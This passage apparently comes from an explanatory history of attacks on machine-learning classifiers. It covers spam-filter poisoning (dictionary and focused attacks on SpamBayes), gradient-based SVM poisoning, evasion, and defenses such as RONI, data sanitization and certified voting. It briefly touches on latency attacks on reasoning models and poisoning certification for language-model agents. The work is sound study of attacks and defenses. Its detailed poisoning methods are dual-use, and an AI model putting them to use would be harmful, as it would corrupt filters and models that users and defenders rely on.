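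The cost formula could cover some of the harm by assigning a small cost to every reply the filter delivers. The defender would then have a reason to block such replies, and Barreno and colleagues noted that some filters already blocked many returned messages. An attacker might therefore need enough holiday notices and handwritten replies to fill the mailbox without returned messages. But the formula adds up costs one mail at a time, whereas the harm here depends on the total, because ten thousand unwanted replies can hide a job offer that would be easy to find among ten.

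The flood is more like a structural attack. The attacker changes how much mail arrives and what kinds, without altering any mail that would have come anyway, and other people write most of what the victim receives. The exploratory game allows this because A_E can produce any test distribution, including one with different proportions of each kind of mail. However, the influence axis classifies attacks only by whether the attacker affected training. Neither disguising one advertisement nor flooding a mailbox affects training, so both attacks are exploratory.

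Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010 that exploratory availability attacks on the learning parts of systems were "not common". They suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service but can't influence training has better options. Their table of earlier research lists only one work in this category, on ordinary denial-of-service attacks.

They suggested two ways to attack a learning system itself. If a network defense blocks every computer from which it detects a break-in attempt, an attacker could forge attempts that seem to come from an innocent computer. The system would correctly detect the attempts but block the wrong computer. An attacker could also delay other people's mail by sending many emails with pictures to a filter that analyzes images, which takes much longer than analyzing text.

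Attacks that exhaust a system with inputs that take a lot of computation now have a large literature. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that make a model do far more work than usual, sometimes without changing its answer. In one reported case, a single innocent-looking prompt caused a reasoning model to generate tens of thousands of tokens. The survey contrasts these attacks with ordinary flooding, which relies on a high volume of requests and can be reduced by limiting their number. An attacker can also prepare the slowdown during training. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) describes an attack that corrupts training so that the model uses more energy later. Attacks that exhaust a system can therefore be causative or exploratory.

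### How "poisoning" and "evasion" replaced the older terms

The Berkeley group used "exploratory" in two slightly different senses. In 2006, an exploratory attacker tried to discover information, for example by probing the system with test cases or analyzing it offline. In 2010, the term covered any attack that exploited the system's mistakes without affecting training, and probing was one technique for doing so. Huang and colleagues used the first sense in their list of definitions and something close to the second in the explanation that followed. They also added a third kind of violation, privacy, in which the attacker uses a system's answers to infer confidential information.

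By then the terms "poisoning" and "evasion" were already in use. Huang and colleagues wrote about poisoning a detector's training data and about "near-optimal evasion", their term for getting a case through with close to the smallest possible loss of value to the attacker. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) defined poisoning as a causative attack that injects crafted points into the training data. Five years later, *Wild Patterns* equated causative attacks with poisoning and exploratory attacks with evasion, and described the newer names as more common.

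"Poisoning" is a fairly good replacement for "causative", but "evasion" covers only part of what "exploratory" meant. Lowd and Meek's test messages only gathered information, and the evasion came later, when the attacker added the good words to spam. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) kept the older term and described attacks in which the attacker first explores a classifier and then exploits what they find. It also cited a 2014 division of exploratory attacks into evasion and reverse engineering (working out how the classifier makes its decisions).

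Other writers used "exploratory" only for information-gathering. Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, listed evasion, poisoning and exploratory attacks as three separate types. In *Attacks, Defenses, And Tools* (2022), exploratory attacks extract private information, such as whether a particular record was in the training data. But *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, also from 2022, still used the term for attacks that tamper with test data.

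The newer vocabulary describes what an attacker does more precisely. The US standards agency NIST (2025), for example, lists evasion, privacy and energy-latency attacks separately at the deployment stage. But the vocabulary no longer has a single term for everything an attacker can do without touching training. Researchers have to classify probing by its purpose, as preparation for evasion or as a breach of privacy, even though the same test messages may serve both. The flooded mailbox fits these categories even less well, because the replies don't evade anything. The table of attacks in *Wild Patterns* has a dash in the cell for availability attacks that use only test data.

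## 2008 to 2012: corrupting the data a filter learns from

Theorists studied corrupted training data well before anyone tried it on a spam filter. In 1993, Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered an attacker who controls a fraction β of the training examples and can give them any content and any label. They proved that, for almost any kind of rule, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε on each class if

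β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

A defender who wants error rates below 10% therefore has to keep the attacker's share of the examples below 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. If the attacker's share stays the same, neither more data nor more computing power helps.

### Two worlds that produce the same mail

The proof describes two worlds in which the defender would receive identical training data. Suppose pill advertisements are always spam and personal letters are always legitimate, but the filter has to learn from examples how to classify raffles and newsletters. In the first world, raffles make up 10% of spam and newsletters 10% of legitimate mail. In the second, newsletters make up 10% of spam and raffles 10% of legitimate mail.

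Suppose an attacker controls one-eleventh of the spam pile and one-eleventh of the legitimate pile used to train a filter. In the first world, raffles make up a tenth of real spam and newsletters make up a tenth of real legitimate mail. The attacker adds newsletters to the spam pile and raffles to the legitimate pile, so that each kind of message makes up one-eleventh of each pile. In the second world, raffles are legitimate and newsletters are spam, and the attacker adds raffles to the spam pile and newsletters to the legitimate pile, which produces the same two piles. Because the training data is the same in both worlds, however the filter classifies raffles and newsletters, it will misclassify 10% of real spam or 10% of real legitimate mail in at least one of the worlds.

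Random mistakes do much less damage than deliberate ones. Kearns and Li cite an earlier result by Angluin and Laird that, for some kinds of rule, a learner can cope with random labelling errors at any rate below one half. The attacker in Kearns and Li's proof does so much harm with so few examples by choosing exactly those that make two possible rules look the same to the learner.

The limit applies to filters that always give the same message the same label. A filter that tosses a coin for every raffle and newsletter misclassifies only 5% of each class in either world. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives an algorithm that approaches this halved error rate in general, using a realistic number of examples.

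Kearns and Li also found that systems that learn from only one class tolerate a far smaller share of bad examples. For rules that require a certain combination of features, that share is below ε/(n − 1), where ε is the target error rate and n is the number of possible features. With 1,000 features and a target of 10%, the limit is about one example in 10,000.

### How one word turns suspicious

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley tested poisoning on the spam filter SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed an organization that retrains its filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over its header. The defender correctly labels every attack email as spam.

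SpamBayes scores a word much as Graham's filter did, but without doubling the legitimate count. If the word occurs in b of n₁ spam emails and g of n₀ legitimate ones, its score is

p = (b/n₁) / (b/n₁ + g/n₀)

SpamBayes then moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, which makes little difference for common words.

Suppose "invoice" occurs in 5 of 1,000 spam emails and 100 of 1,000 legitimate ones. Its score is .005/(.005 + .1), or about .05, which is strong evidence that an email is legitimate. The attacker then sends 100 spam emails that contain the word. After retraining, "invoice" occurs in 105 of 1,100 spam emails, or 9.5%, and its score is .095/(.095 + .1), or about .49.

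SpamBayes ignores words that score between .4 and .6, so at .49 the word no longer helps real invoices get through. It would take about 171 attack emails to push the score above .6, where the word would start to count against the invoices.

Common legitimate words resist this attack better than rare ones. In the earlier example with Graham's formula, the same share of attack mail raised "invoice" to .82 because the word occurred in only 1% of legitimate mail instead of 10%. A competitor's name found in one legitimate email out of 1,000, and in no spam, would reach about .99 after 100 attack emails. An early blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy center, suggested that attackers might therefore choose words about to become common, such as "Fahrenheit" just before the release of Michael Moore's film.

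### A dictionary in every email

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail can poison SpamBayes with emails that contain as many words as possible, which Nelson and colleagues called the dictionary attack. They reasoned that this was the best attack because raising a word's score in SpamBayes never lowers the score of an email that contains it. They tried two word lists, an English dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most common words in postings to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

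They tested it on the TREC 2005 corpus, a public collection of 92,189 emails based on mail from the energy company Enron. With 10,000 training emails, half of them spam, an attacker using the Usenet list needed 101 more emails, or 1% of the total, to make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

Barreno and colleagues reported a similar test in 2010 with about 1,000 training emails, so the attacker's 1% was about ten emails. The table shows how the filter classified legitimate mail. The last row is a theoretical worst case in which the attack emails contain every word that could occur.

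| Words in the attack emails | Delivered | Marked "unsure" | Marked spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The Usenet list did more harm than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. A user who loses half their legitimate mail will probably turn the filter off, and then the spammer's advertisements get through.

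The 1% figure understates the attack's size because it is a share of messages, and the attack emails were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, those in the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. Mason (2008), in a message to the SpamBayes mailing list titled *interesting paper*, suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from each email.

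Mason also pointed out that the idea was four years old. Graham-Cumming had described a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The share of flagged mail that was spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Mason had not seen spammers use such attacks since.

### Blocking one expected message

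In a focused attack, the attacker tries to block a single email that they know is coming. Nelson and colleagues gave the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving competing bids. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of rival companies, their products and their employees. Once the filter has learned from these emails, a real bid with those names looks like spam.

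The attack can work even if the attacker guesses only some of the target email's words, because the guessed words rise sharply in score while the others fall only slightly. In the 2010 tests, attack emails again made up 1% of about 1,000 emails. An attacker who guessed 30% of the target's words kept that email out of the inbox 70% of the time, usually by getting the filter to mark it "unsure". An attacker who guessed half the words succeeded 94% of the time.

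### Rejecting emails that do harm

The Berkeley group's main defense, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), was to test every new email before learning from it. The defender trains one small filter with the email and one without it, then compares how well they classify a set of messages whose labels are known. After repeating this with several training sets, the defender rejects the email if it reduces accuracy much more than ordinary emails do.

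This defense rejected every dictionary email and restored the filter's accuracy to what it would have been without an attack. It was much less effective against focused attacks, as the table shows.

| Target's words guessed | Target delivered, no defense | Target delivered, with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI's test can detect dictionary emails because they make the filter worse on all kinds of mail. A focused email affects how the filter classifies only one future message, which may not resemble anything in the test set, so the test can miss it. Even when the attacker had guessed every word of that message, RONI rejected only a quarter of the attack emails.

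The defense also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. It rejected about 3% of ordinary emails, and the share of legitimate mail delivered fell from 97% to 95%, although the share of spam caught rose from 80% to 87%. Training took about a hundred times as long in an implementation that Barreno and colleagues had not optimized. They also warned that the filter might be slow to learn new kinds of spam, because the first examples of a new kind can appear to reduce its accuracy.

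Nelson and colleagues tried a defense that required less computation, resetting the filter's thresholds after each round of training. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together, so a higher threshold might still separate them. The filter then stopped marking legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure".

### Calculating the most harmful example

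The SpamBayes attacks relied on knowing how one filter scores words. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov instead calculated which training example would do the most damage. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary, leaving as wide a gap as possible on both sides. Examples close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine its position.

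The attacker adds one example with features x and a fixed label y. The problem has two levels, because the attacker has to predict how the defender's training will respond:

maximize over x: L(validation data, θ*)

where θ* minimizes L_train(training data plus (x, y), θ)

Here L is the classifier's loss on a separate set of examples that the attacker uses to measure the damage, θ stands for the classifier's parameters, and L_train is the objective the defender minimizes in training. The attacker controls x directly but can affect θ* only through training.

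Finding the best x is usually too hard to do exactly, so the attacker improves it in small steps. The rate at which the damage changes as x moves is the product of two other rates:

dL/dx = (dθ*/dx) × (dL/dθ*)

The first describes how much the trained parameters shift when x moves, and the second describes how much the loss changes when the parameters shift.

Suppose a much simpler filter gives each email a single score and puts its threshold halfway between the average for spam and the average for legitimate mail. The legitimate average is 0 and nine spam emails all score 10, so the threshold is 5. The attacker adds a tenth spam email with score x. The spam average becomes 9 + x/10 and the threshold becomes 4.5 + x/20, so dθ*/dx is 1/20. Lowering x lowers the threshold and makes the filter flag more legitimate mail. At x = −30, the threshold is 3.

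For a support vector machine, the first rate is harder to find because there is no simple formula for the boundary. But the best boundary must satisfy certain equations, which must still hold after x moves slightly. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used these equations to calculate how the boundary shifts. In their attack, x starts as a copy of a real example with the wrong label. The attack retrains the classifier, moves x slightly in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and repeats until the loss stops rising.

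They tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using the pairs 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. Each classifier learned from 100 images. In the runs they illustrate, a single added image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Changing only the image's label did much less harm. The attack on 7 and 1 gradually straightened the lower part of a 7 labeled "1" until it looked more like a 1.

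One image was about 1% of the training data, far below Kearns and Li's limit for such error rates. Their limit describes the best any algorithm could do with plenty of data. This classifier had only 100 training examples, and its training method was sensitive to extreme points. A support vector machine penalizes an example more the further it lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so one badly placed example can outweigh many ordinary ones. The attacker in these tests also knew all the training data, which the paper describes as usually unrealistic.

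### Control of examples and control of labels

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov identified the need to control labels as an important practical limit on their attack on the support vector machine. A spammer can send any message, but the recipient decides whether it is spam. The Berkeley scheme puts this attack in the same class as the one on SpamBayes because both influence training, even though the attack on the support vector machine requires control over labels that most spammers don't have.

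Whether an attacker needs to choose the labels on training messages depends on the goal. An attacker who wants the filter to block legitimate mail can put words common in that mail into spam, which will be labeled as spam anyway. Barreno and colleagues judged that choosing labels would add little to such an attack. Getting spam delivered requires spam words to appear in mail labeled legitimate, which is much easier to arrange if the attacker can choose the labels.

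An attacker can sometimes poison a filter with correctly labelled examples too. The harmless rewording of the watch advertisement, for example, belongs in the legitimate pile. Researchers now call an attack clean-label poisoning if a careful person would give every poisoned example the same label it already has. The dictionary and focused attacks also fit this description, because their emails really are unwanted.

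Other attackers, such as webmail users who wrongly report other people's mail, control labels but not examples. Blanc describes a worst case in which the attacker sees all the training data and can corrupt a chosen share η of it. Against a deterministic classifier, this attacker can force an error rate of about 2η by changing only the labels, the same rate they could force by changing the examples as well.

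### Does checking the data stop the attack?

All these attacks assume that the defender learns from whatever arrives. A defender could instead check the data first, or wait before using it.

Automatic checks work well against attackers who don't expect them. The spam email at −30 in the simple example is effective because it is far from other spam, which also makes it easy to spot. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) found that removing unusual examples before training greatly reduced the damage from calculated attacks. Examples with only their labels changed did less damage to an unprotected classifier but were much harder to detect.

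Attackers can get past methods that remove unusual training examples if they plan for them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five such methods in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. One method discards examples that have no close neighbors, so they placed poisoned examples close together. Against other methods, they searched only among examples that the method would accept. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate on the Enron spam dataset from 3% to 24%. But the attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. Koh and colleagues considered only automatic checks, and noted that an email could pass these and still look strange to a person.

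Checks work better when the defender has some data that the attacker could not touch. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained a classifier to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart and added 30% poisoned data. When the check compared each example with the true average of its class, no attack they tried raised the error rate above 4%. When the defender had to estimate the averages from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error rate to 40%. Even with the true averages, 3% poisoned data raised the error rate on film reviews from 12% to 23%, because text has many irrelevant features, which give the attacker more ways to get past the check.

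People can catch some of what automatic checks miss. Anyone who saw an email containing 90,000 unrelated words would probably refuse to train on it. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied to Mason that choosing training emails by hand already felt like using RONI. But someone checking by hand would have much less reason to reject the harmless message about buying a watch, or a short spam that mentions a few companies, because both would be correctly labeled. Training only on the filter's mistakes may not help either, since Nelson and colleagues noted that an attacker may be able to design emails that the filter misclassifies.

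Delaying retraining makes attacks harder, though it doesn't remove the poisoned mail. Barreno and colleagues observed that the watch attack works only if the filter retrains on the harmless messages before the advertisements arrive. If the defender waits a month before training on new mail, the attacker has to start a month earlier, and a contractor has to predict a rival's bid further in advance. The defender can use the time to investigate complaints, but the filter also learns about new spam a month late. This makes evasion easier, since Lowd and Meek's defense against disguised spam depended on frequent retraining.

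### What a certified defense guarantees

Tests show only that a defense stops the attacks tried, while a certified defense has a proof covering every attack within a stated budget. Steinhardt and colleagues calculated that no attack of the size they tested could push the error rate on the digits 1 and 7 above 7% if the check used the true averages. This certificate was approximate because it assumed that the clean data set was large enough to be representative and that the check removed nothing important from it.

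*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gets a guarantee more simply. The defender splits the training data into separate groups, trains one classifier on each, and has the classifiers vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a group based on its contents, so adding or removing one example affects only one group and can change at most one vote.

Suppose 1,000 filters vote on an email, and 700 classify it as legitimate while 300 classify it as spam. Each changed vote narrows the gap by two. An attacker who adds or removes up to 199 training emails therefore can't change the result, even with complete knowledge of the system. In general, the result survives k changes if the winner leads by at least 2k + 1 votes. A dictionary email counts as one change, however many words it contains.

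The certificate applies to one classification at a time and guarantees only that the classification will stay the same, not that it is correct. It also does not protect against evasion, since a spammer may still find words that fool most of the 1,000 filters.

The guarantee can cover only a small number of added examples. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images, or about 0.8% of the 60,000 training images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, they could do so against only nine, or about 0.02% of the 50,000 training images. A spammer can easily send more than 500 emails, so such a guarantee would be of little use to a mail provider unless the provider limited how much training data any one sender could supply.

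With more groups, an attacker has to change more votes, but each classifier learns from less data and makes more mistakes. This tradeoff may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to get a case right, a learner trained on N examples can withstand only about N/n poisoned ones. If so, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided its classifiers learn from as few examples as possible.

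Voting is still the leading certified defense against general poisoning, according to *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026). The paper improves the guarantee for attackers who can change only labels. The standard proof assumes that one wrong label is enough to change a classifier's vote, which is often too pessimistic. Suppose ten classifiers vote eight to two. The standard guarantee covers only two changed labels. If the defender can show that changing any one classifier's vote takes at least 40 wrong labels, the attacker needs at least 120 to change three votes and produce a tie. On CIFAR-10, this method with ten groups withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels, at the median, than the standard method with 1,000 groups. The calculation is exact only for a mathematical idealization of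 very wide neural networks.

Other recent work certifies an ordinary classifier without splitting its data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a general method for standard training that determines exactly whether an attack within the budget can succeed. Such exact calculations can be very slow, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that an earlier one, for label changes, was practical only with a few hundred training examples.

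Researchers have also extended voting to kinds of data it did not originally fit. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies it to networks of linked records, where one record may depend on another, by putting each link and each label in exactly one group. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts it to language models, which choose one token after another. A changed token affects everything that follows, and many changes are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker certify separately that the output will stay the same and that a particular harmful output will not appear. In one test, they could rule out chosen harmful actions by an AI agent even if an attacker had altered 0.5% of the data used to train it further. The main drawback is that the method is slow, because every model in the vote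 has to run whenever the system produces text.

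## 2014: capability as control over parts of the data distribution

The poisoning experiments of 2008 to 2012 measured the attacker's strength in different ways, such as a percentage of the emails or a single mislabeled image. The Berkeley scheme put all these attacks in one class because they all influenced training. In 2014, Biggio and colleagues proposed describing capability in enough detail for a defender to simulate an attack before deploying a classifier.

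An ordinary test splits the collected data at random into a training set and a test set. Both follow the same distribution, so the result shows how the classifier performs if nobody interferes. Biggio and colleagues wanted defenders to run a "what-if analysis" instead. The defender decides what an attacker might want, know and be able to change, builds the training and test sets that such an attacker would produce, and trains and tests the classifier on them.

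### Four parts of capability

Their description of capability has four parts:

- whether the attacker can influence the training data or only the test data
- whether the attack changes the class priors, and by how much
- how many training and test cases of each class the attacker controls
- which features the attacker can change, and how far

The last part includes practical limits on how features can change. A spammer who adds fifty words to a message also makes it longer, so both changes affect a filter that measures length as well as words. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) considers a detector that finds malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF can break the file, but adding one is easy, so the attacker in the paper can raise the counts but not lower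 them. Even with this limit, five to ten added keywords were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear classifier whose weights the attacker knew.

### One formula, used twice

To turn these four parts into data, Biggio and colleagues described each case by three variables. Y is its class, legitimate or malicious. A is true if the attacker has manipulated the case and false otherwise. X stands for its features. The probability of any combination is

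p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A | Y) p(X | Y, A)

The term p(Y) is the class prior, such as the share of mail that is spam. The term p(A | Y) is the share of each class that the attacker has manipulated. The term p(X | Y, A) describes how often each combination of features occurs within each class, counted separately for manipulated and untouched cases.

The defender writes the formula once for the training data and once for the test data. Any term the attack does not affect keeps the value measured on clean data.

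Suppose "meeting" occurs in 30% of legitimate mail and 5% of ordinary spam. A spammer controls 40% of the spam and puts the word in 90% of those messages. The share of all spam that contains it becomes

.4 × .9 + .6 × .05 = .39

If this happens only in the test data, it is evasion. The filter still treats "meeting" as six times as common in legitimate mail, although the word is now more common in spam. If it happens in the training data, it is poisoning. The filter learns that "meeting" is slightly more typical of spam, so the word no longer helps real invitations get through.

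The next table shows which terms each kind of attack changes.

| Attack | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising spam that the spammer would have sent anyway | No change | Manipulated share of spam, and its features |
| Adding crafted spam to the training pile | Manipulated share of spam, its features, and usually the class prior | No change |
| Sending more of the same spam | No change until the filter retrains | Class prior |

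In the last row, A stays false even for mail that the attacker wrote, because its features follow the same distribution as other spam.

### When only the class prior changes

Statisticians call a change in p(Y) with p(X | Y) fixed "label shift", the term used in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026). Each mail's likelihood ratio stays correct, but the threshold becomes wrong. As *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes, the classifier's probabilities remain biased towards the prior in its training data, but a defender can estimate the new prior without labels.

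One way to estimate the share of mail that is spam is to count how many messages a filter flags. Suppose the filter catches 90% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail. If it flags 72% of this week's mail, then about 80% of that mail is spam, because .8 × .9 + .2 × .01 = .722. But this works only if the spam looks the same as before. If spammers also disguise their mail, so that the filter catches only 45% of it, the filter flags 36%. The same calculation then gives a spam share of 40%, half the real value.

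A defender who sees only unlabeled mail may not know which way to move the threshold. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) proves this for the case where the scores of legitimate mail and spam each follow a bell curve. Suppose legitimate mail scores −1 on average and spam +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and both kinds of error are equally bad. The average score of all mail then rises from 0 to 0.5. If this is because the share of spam has risen from 50% to 75%, the best threshold falls from 0 to about −0.55. If it is because every score has risen by 0.5, the best threshold rises to 0.5. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes has roughly the second effect.

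Some defenses avoid having to estimate the prior. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) described a "chosen-intrusion rate attack", in which the attacker decides how often to attack. In its example, computers in a network are supposed to forward each other's packets (small units of data), and a watchdog program reports those that don't. The watchdog catches 75% of dropped packets but also reports half of those forwarded correctly. An operator who always believes the watchdog is wrong half the time when a computer drops nothing, and one who always ignores it is wrong every time when a computer drops everything. The best policy is to ignore the watchdog at random one time in five, which makes the operator wrong 40% of the time, whatever share of packets the computer drops.

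### Building the attacked data

Biggio and colleagues gave a procedure for producing a training or test set under attack. The defender starts with an ordinary split of clean data and sorts it into legitimate and malicious cases. Any existing method of simulating an attack can supply the manipulated cases. The defender then repeats three steps until the set is large enough:

1. Draw a class from p(Y).
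2. Draw "manipulated" or "untouched" from p(A | Y) for that class.
3. Draw a case from p(X | Y, A) if there is a formula for it. Otherwise, pick one at random from the matching pile and leave it there, so that it can come up again.

A set of 1,000 emails, 80% of them spam and a quarter of that spam manipulated, contains about 200 legitimate emails, 600 ordinary spam emails and 200 attack emails. The defender trains and tests the classifier on sets built this way, then repeats the test with a stronger attack.

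Some attacks require drawing the data in a different order. In the attack on support vector machines, the best new example depends on those already in the training data, so the defender first draws all the classes and the untouched cases, then adds the attack cases one at a time.

### Three systems under attack

Biggio and colleagues applied the method to three systems. In the spam scenario, the TREC 2007 test, changing 30 to 50 words got all the spam through the filter.

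| | Spam filter | Face and fingerprint check | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Get any spam delivered | Pass as one particular user | Get any intrusion past |
| Attacker's knowledge | Features, type of classifier and weights | The user's identity and which traits the system checks | Features, and that the detector learns from one class |
| Malicious share of training data | Unchanged | Unchanged | Raised to a chosen maximum |
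| Manipulated cases | All spam in the test data | All impostors in the test data | All malicious packets in the training data |
| What the attacker can change | Any words, up to a maximum number | One of two scores | Every feature |

The biometric system compares a person's face and fingerprint with stored records and scores the similarity of each. It accepts the person if the two scores together are sufficiently more typical of genuine users than of impostors. Biggio and colleagues tested the widespread belief that an impostor would have to fake both traits. They used scores from 517 people and replaced one of each impostor's two scores with the genuine user's, as if the impostor had made a perfect copy. At a threshold that accepted 90% of genuine users, the system normally accepted 0.1% of impostors. With a perfect copy of the face it accepted 10%, and with a perfect copy of the fingerprint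 about 70%. Real copies may do worse, and Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that assuming perfect ones might be too pessimistic.

They remarked that changing the class priors does not matter for this system, because it uses only the ratio between the two distributions of scores. The priors do not affect its error rates, but the number of impostors who get in still depends on how many try. At the normal error rates, if 1% of attempts come from impostors, about one accepted person in 89,000 is an impostor. If half of attempts do, about one in 900 is.

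### Poisoning an intrusion detector

The third system looks for unusual network traffic. It learns only from traffic presumed to be normal and raises an alarm when a packet looks different. Because normal traffic changes over time, the detector periodically retrains on recent, unlabeled packets.

The detector represents a packet only by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in it. An attacker can therefore shuffle the bytes of a packet from a planned intrusion, and the detector can't distinguish the result from the original. The shuffled packet is harmless, so the operator has little reason to discard it. Once the detector has learned that such packets are normal, the real intrusion may get through.

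Biggio and colleagues trained the detector on 20,000 legitimate packets that a web server had received in one day. They tested it on 20,000 from the next day, plus 205 packets from real intrusions. They then added attack packets to the training data until these made up half of it, stopping there because they thought it unrealistic for an attacker to control the majority of the data. They measured performance by the detection rate across all thresholds with false positive rates of up to 10%.

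The detector was a support vector machine, tested with two values of γ, a setting that determines how far each training packet's influence reaches. Without an attack, γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than γ = 0.01. Under attack, performance with γ = 0.5 dropped suddenly, and it was already the worse choice when attack packets made up about 1% of the training data. With γ = 0.01, performance hardly changed until their share exceeded 30%, and then fell only slightly.

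A training packet's influence decreases with distance d according to exp(−γd²). At a squared distance of 10, a packet keeps 90% of its influence if γ is 0.01 but less than 1% if γ is 0.5. The detector forms a separate peak of "normality" around each training packet, including the attacker's, when γ is 0.5, whereas the many legitimate packets outweigh a few unusual ones when γ is 0.01.

Biggio and colleagues concluded that the designer should choose γ = 0.01 and accept slightly lower accuracy, unless an attacker could realistically supply at most 1% of the training data, which was only about 200 packets in this test. However, the attack was strong because the added packets had exactly the same features as the intrusions in the test. An attacker who had to change the intrusion later would probably do less well.

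### One attack, two categories

In this test, the malicious share of the training data, p(Y = malicious), rises from zero to the chosen maximum. All the malicious packets come from the attacker, so p(A = true | malicious) is 1. The attack is poisoning because it corrupts what the detector learns, but it also resembles a structural attack because it changes a class prior and doesn't alter any existing packet.

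This overlap is common. Biggio, Corona and colleagues describe the attack on support vector machines in the same way, because adding crafted examples of one class changes both that class's features and its share of the data. An attacker who wants to keep the prior unchanged has to add examples of both classes in proportion or tamper with existing examples.

One of the two changes can matter much more than the other. In the dictionary attack, 101 extra spams raised the spam share of a 10,000-email training set from 50% to only 50.5%, so the damage came almost entirely from their words. The intrusion detector doesn't use class labels, and the malicious share matters only as the amount of poison. But if a filter estimates the prior from its training mail, enough ordinary spam would lower its threshold even if every word kept its old score.

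A defender can use the sampling procedure to separate the effect of a changed prior from the effect of changed features. One run adds ordinary spam to the training data, and another adds the same amount of crafted spam. The prior is the same in both, so any difference in the results comes from the features. Because a single attack can change the data in several of these ways, poisoning, evasion and a changed prior are easier to tell apart as changes to the data than as kinds of attack.

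### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes which cases occur, but not what mistakes about them cost. Suppose the website advertised in a spam campaign starts installing malware on visitors' computers. The emails contain the same words and arrive in the same numbers, so every term in the formula stays the same. But if a missed spam now does ten times as much harm, the right threshold falls to a tenth of its old value. Cárdenas and colleagues had kept the two apart in their formula for a detector's expected cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, it is

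(1 − p) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm + p × miss rate × cost of a miss

where p is the share of events that are intrusions. An attacker can make the detector more expensive to rely on by raising p, by evading it more often, or by doing more damage each time. The 2014 model can represent only the first two.

The formula also deals in shares, not totals, so it misses the harm that a flood of unwanted replies does through sheer volume.

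Finally, the formula leaves out attackers who tamper with the model itself. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a customer who supplies the training data but pays an outside company to train the model. If the company is dishonest, clean data do not protect the customer, who can only check the finished model on a separate set of examples.

### How the later survey simplified the scheme

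In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli reduced capability to two parts: whether the attacker can influence training, and how the attacker can manipulate the data. The attacker starts with a set of cases D and looks for the altered set D′ that solves

maximize 𝒜(D′, θ) over all D′ in Φ(D)

Here Φ(D) contains every version of the cases that the attacker can produce, θ is what the attacker knows, and 𝒜 measures how well the attack achieves its goal. This formula covers both evasion and poisoning, but class priors no longer appear as a separate part of capability. A spammer who sends more of the same mail changes the amount of spam, which is hard to describe as altering a set of cases.

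The survey kept the practice of testing against increasingly strong attacks. It recommended plotting a classifier's accuracy against attack strength, such as the number of poisoned examples, because the classifier that does best without an attack may do worst under a strong one. Biggio and Roli also warned that defenders can simulate only the attacks they have thought of.

Researchers still vary the attacker's share of the data. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) does so for image classifiers that keep adapting to the images they classify. When the attacker supplied half of each batch, the attack succeeded 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the adaptation method. It succeeded less often when the attacker supplied 20%. The 2014 scheme distinguishes attackers who can reach the training data from those who can reach only the test data, but that distinction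 is unclear for these classifiers because the same images serve as both.

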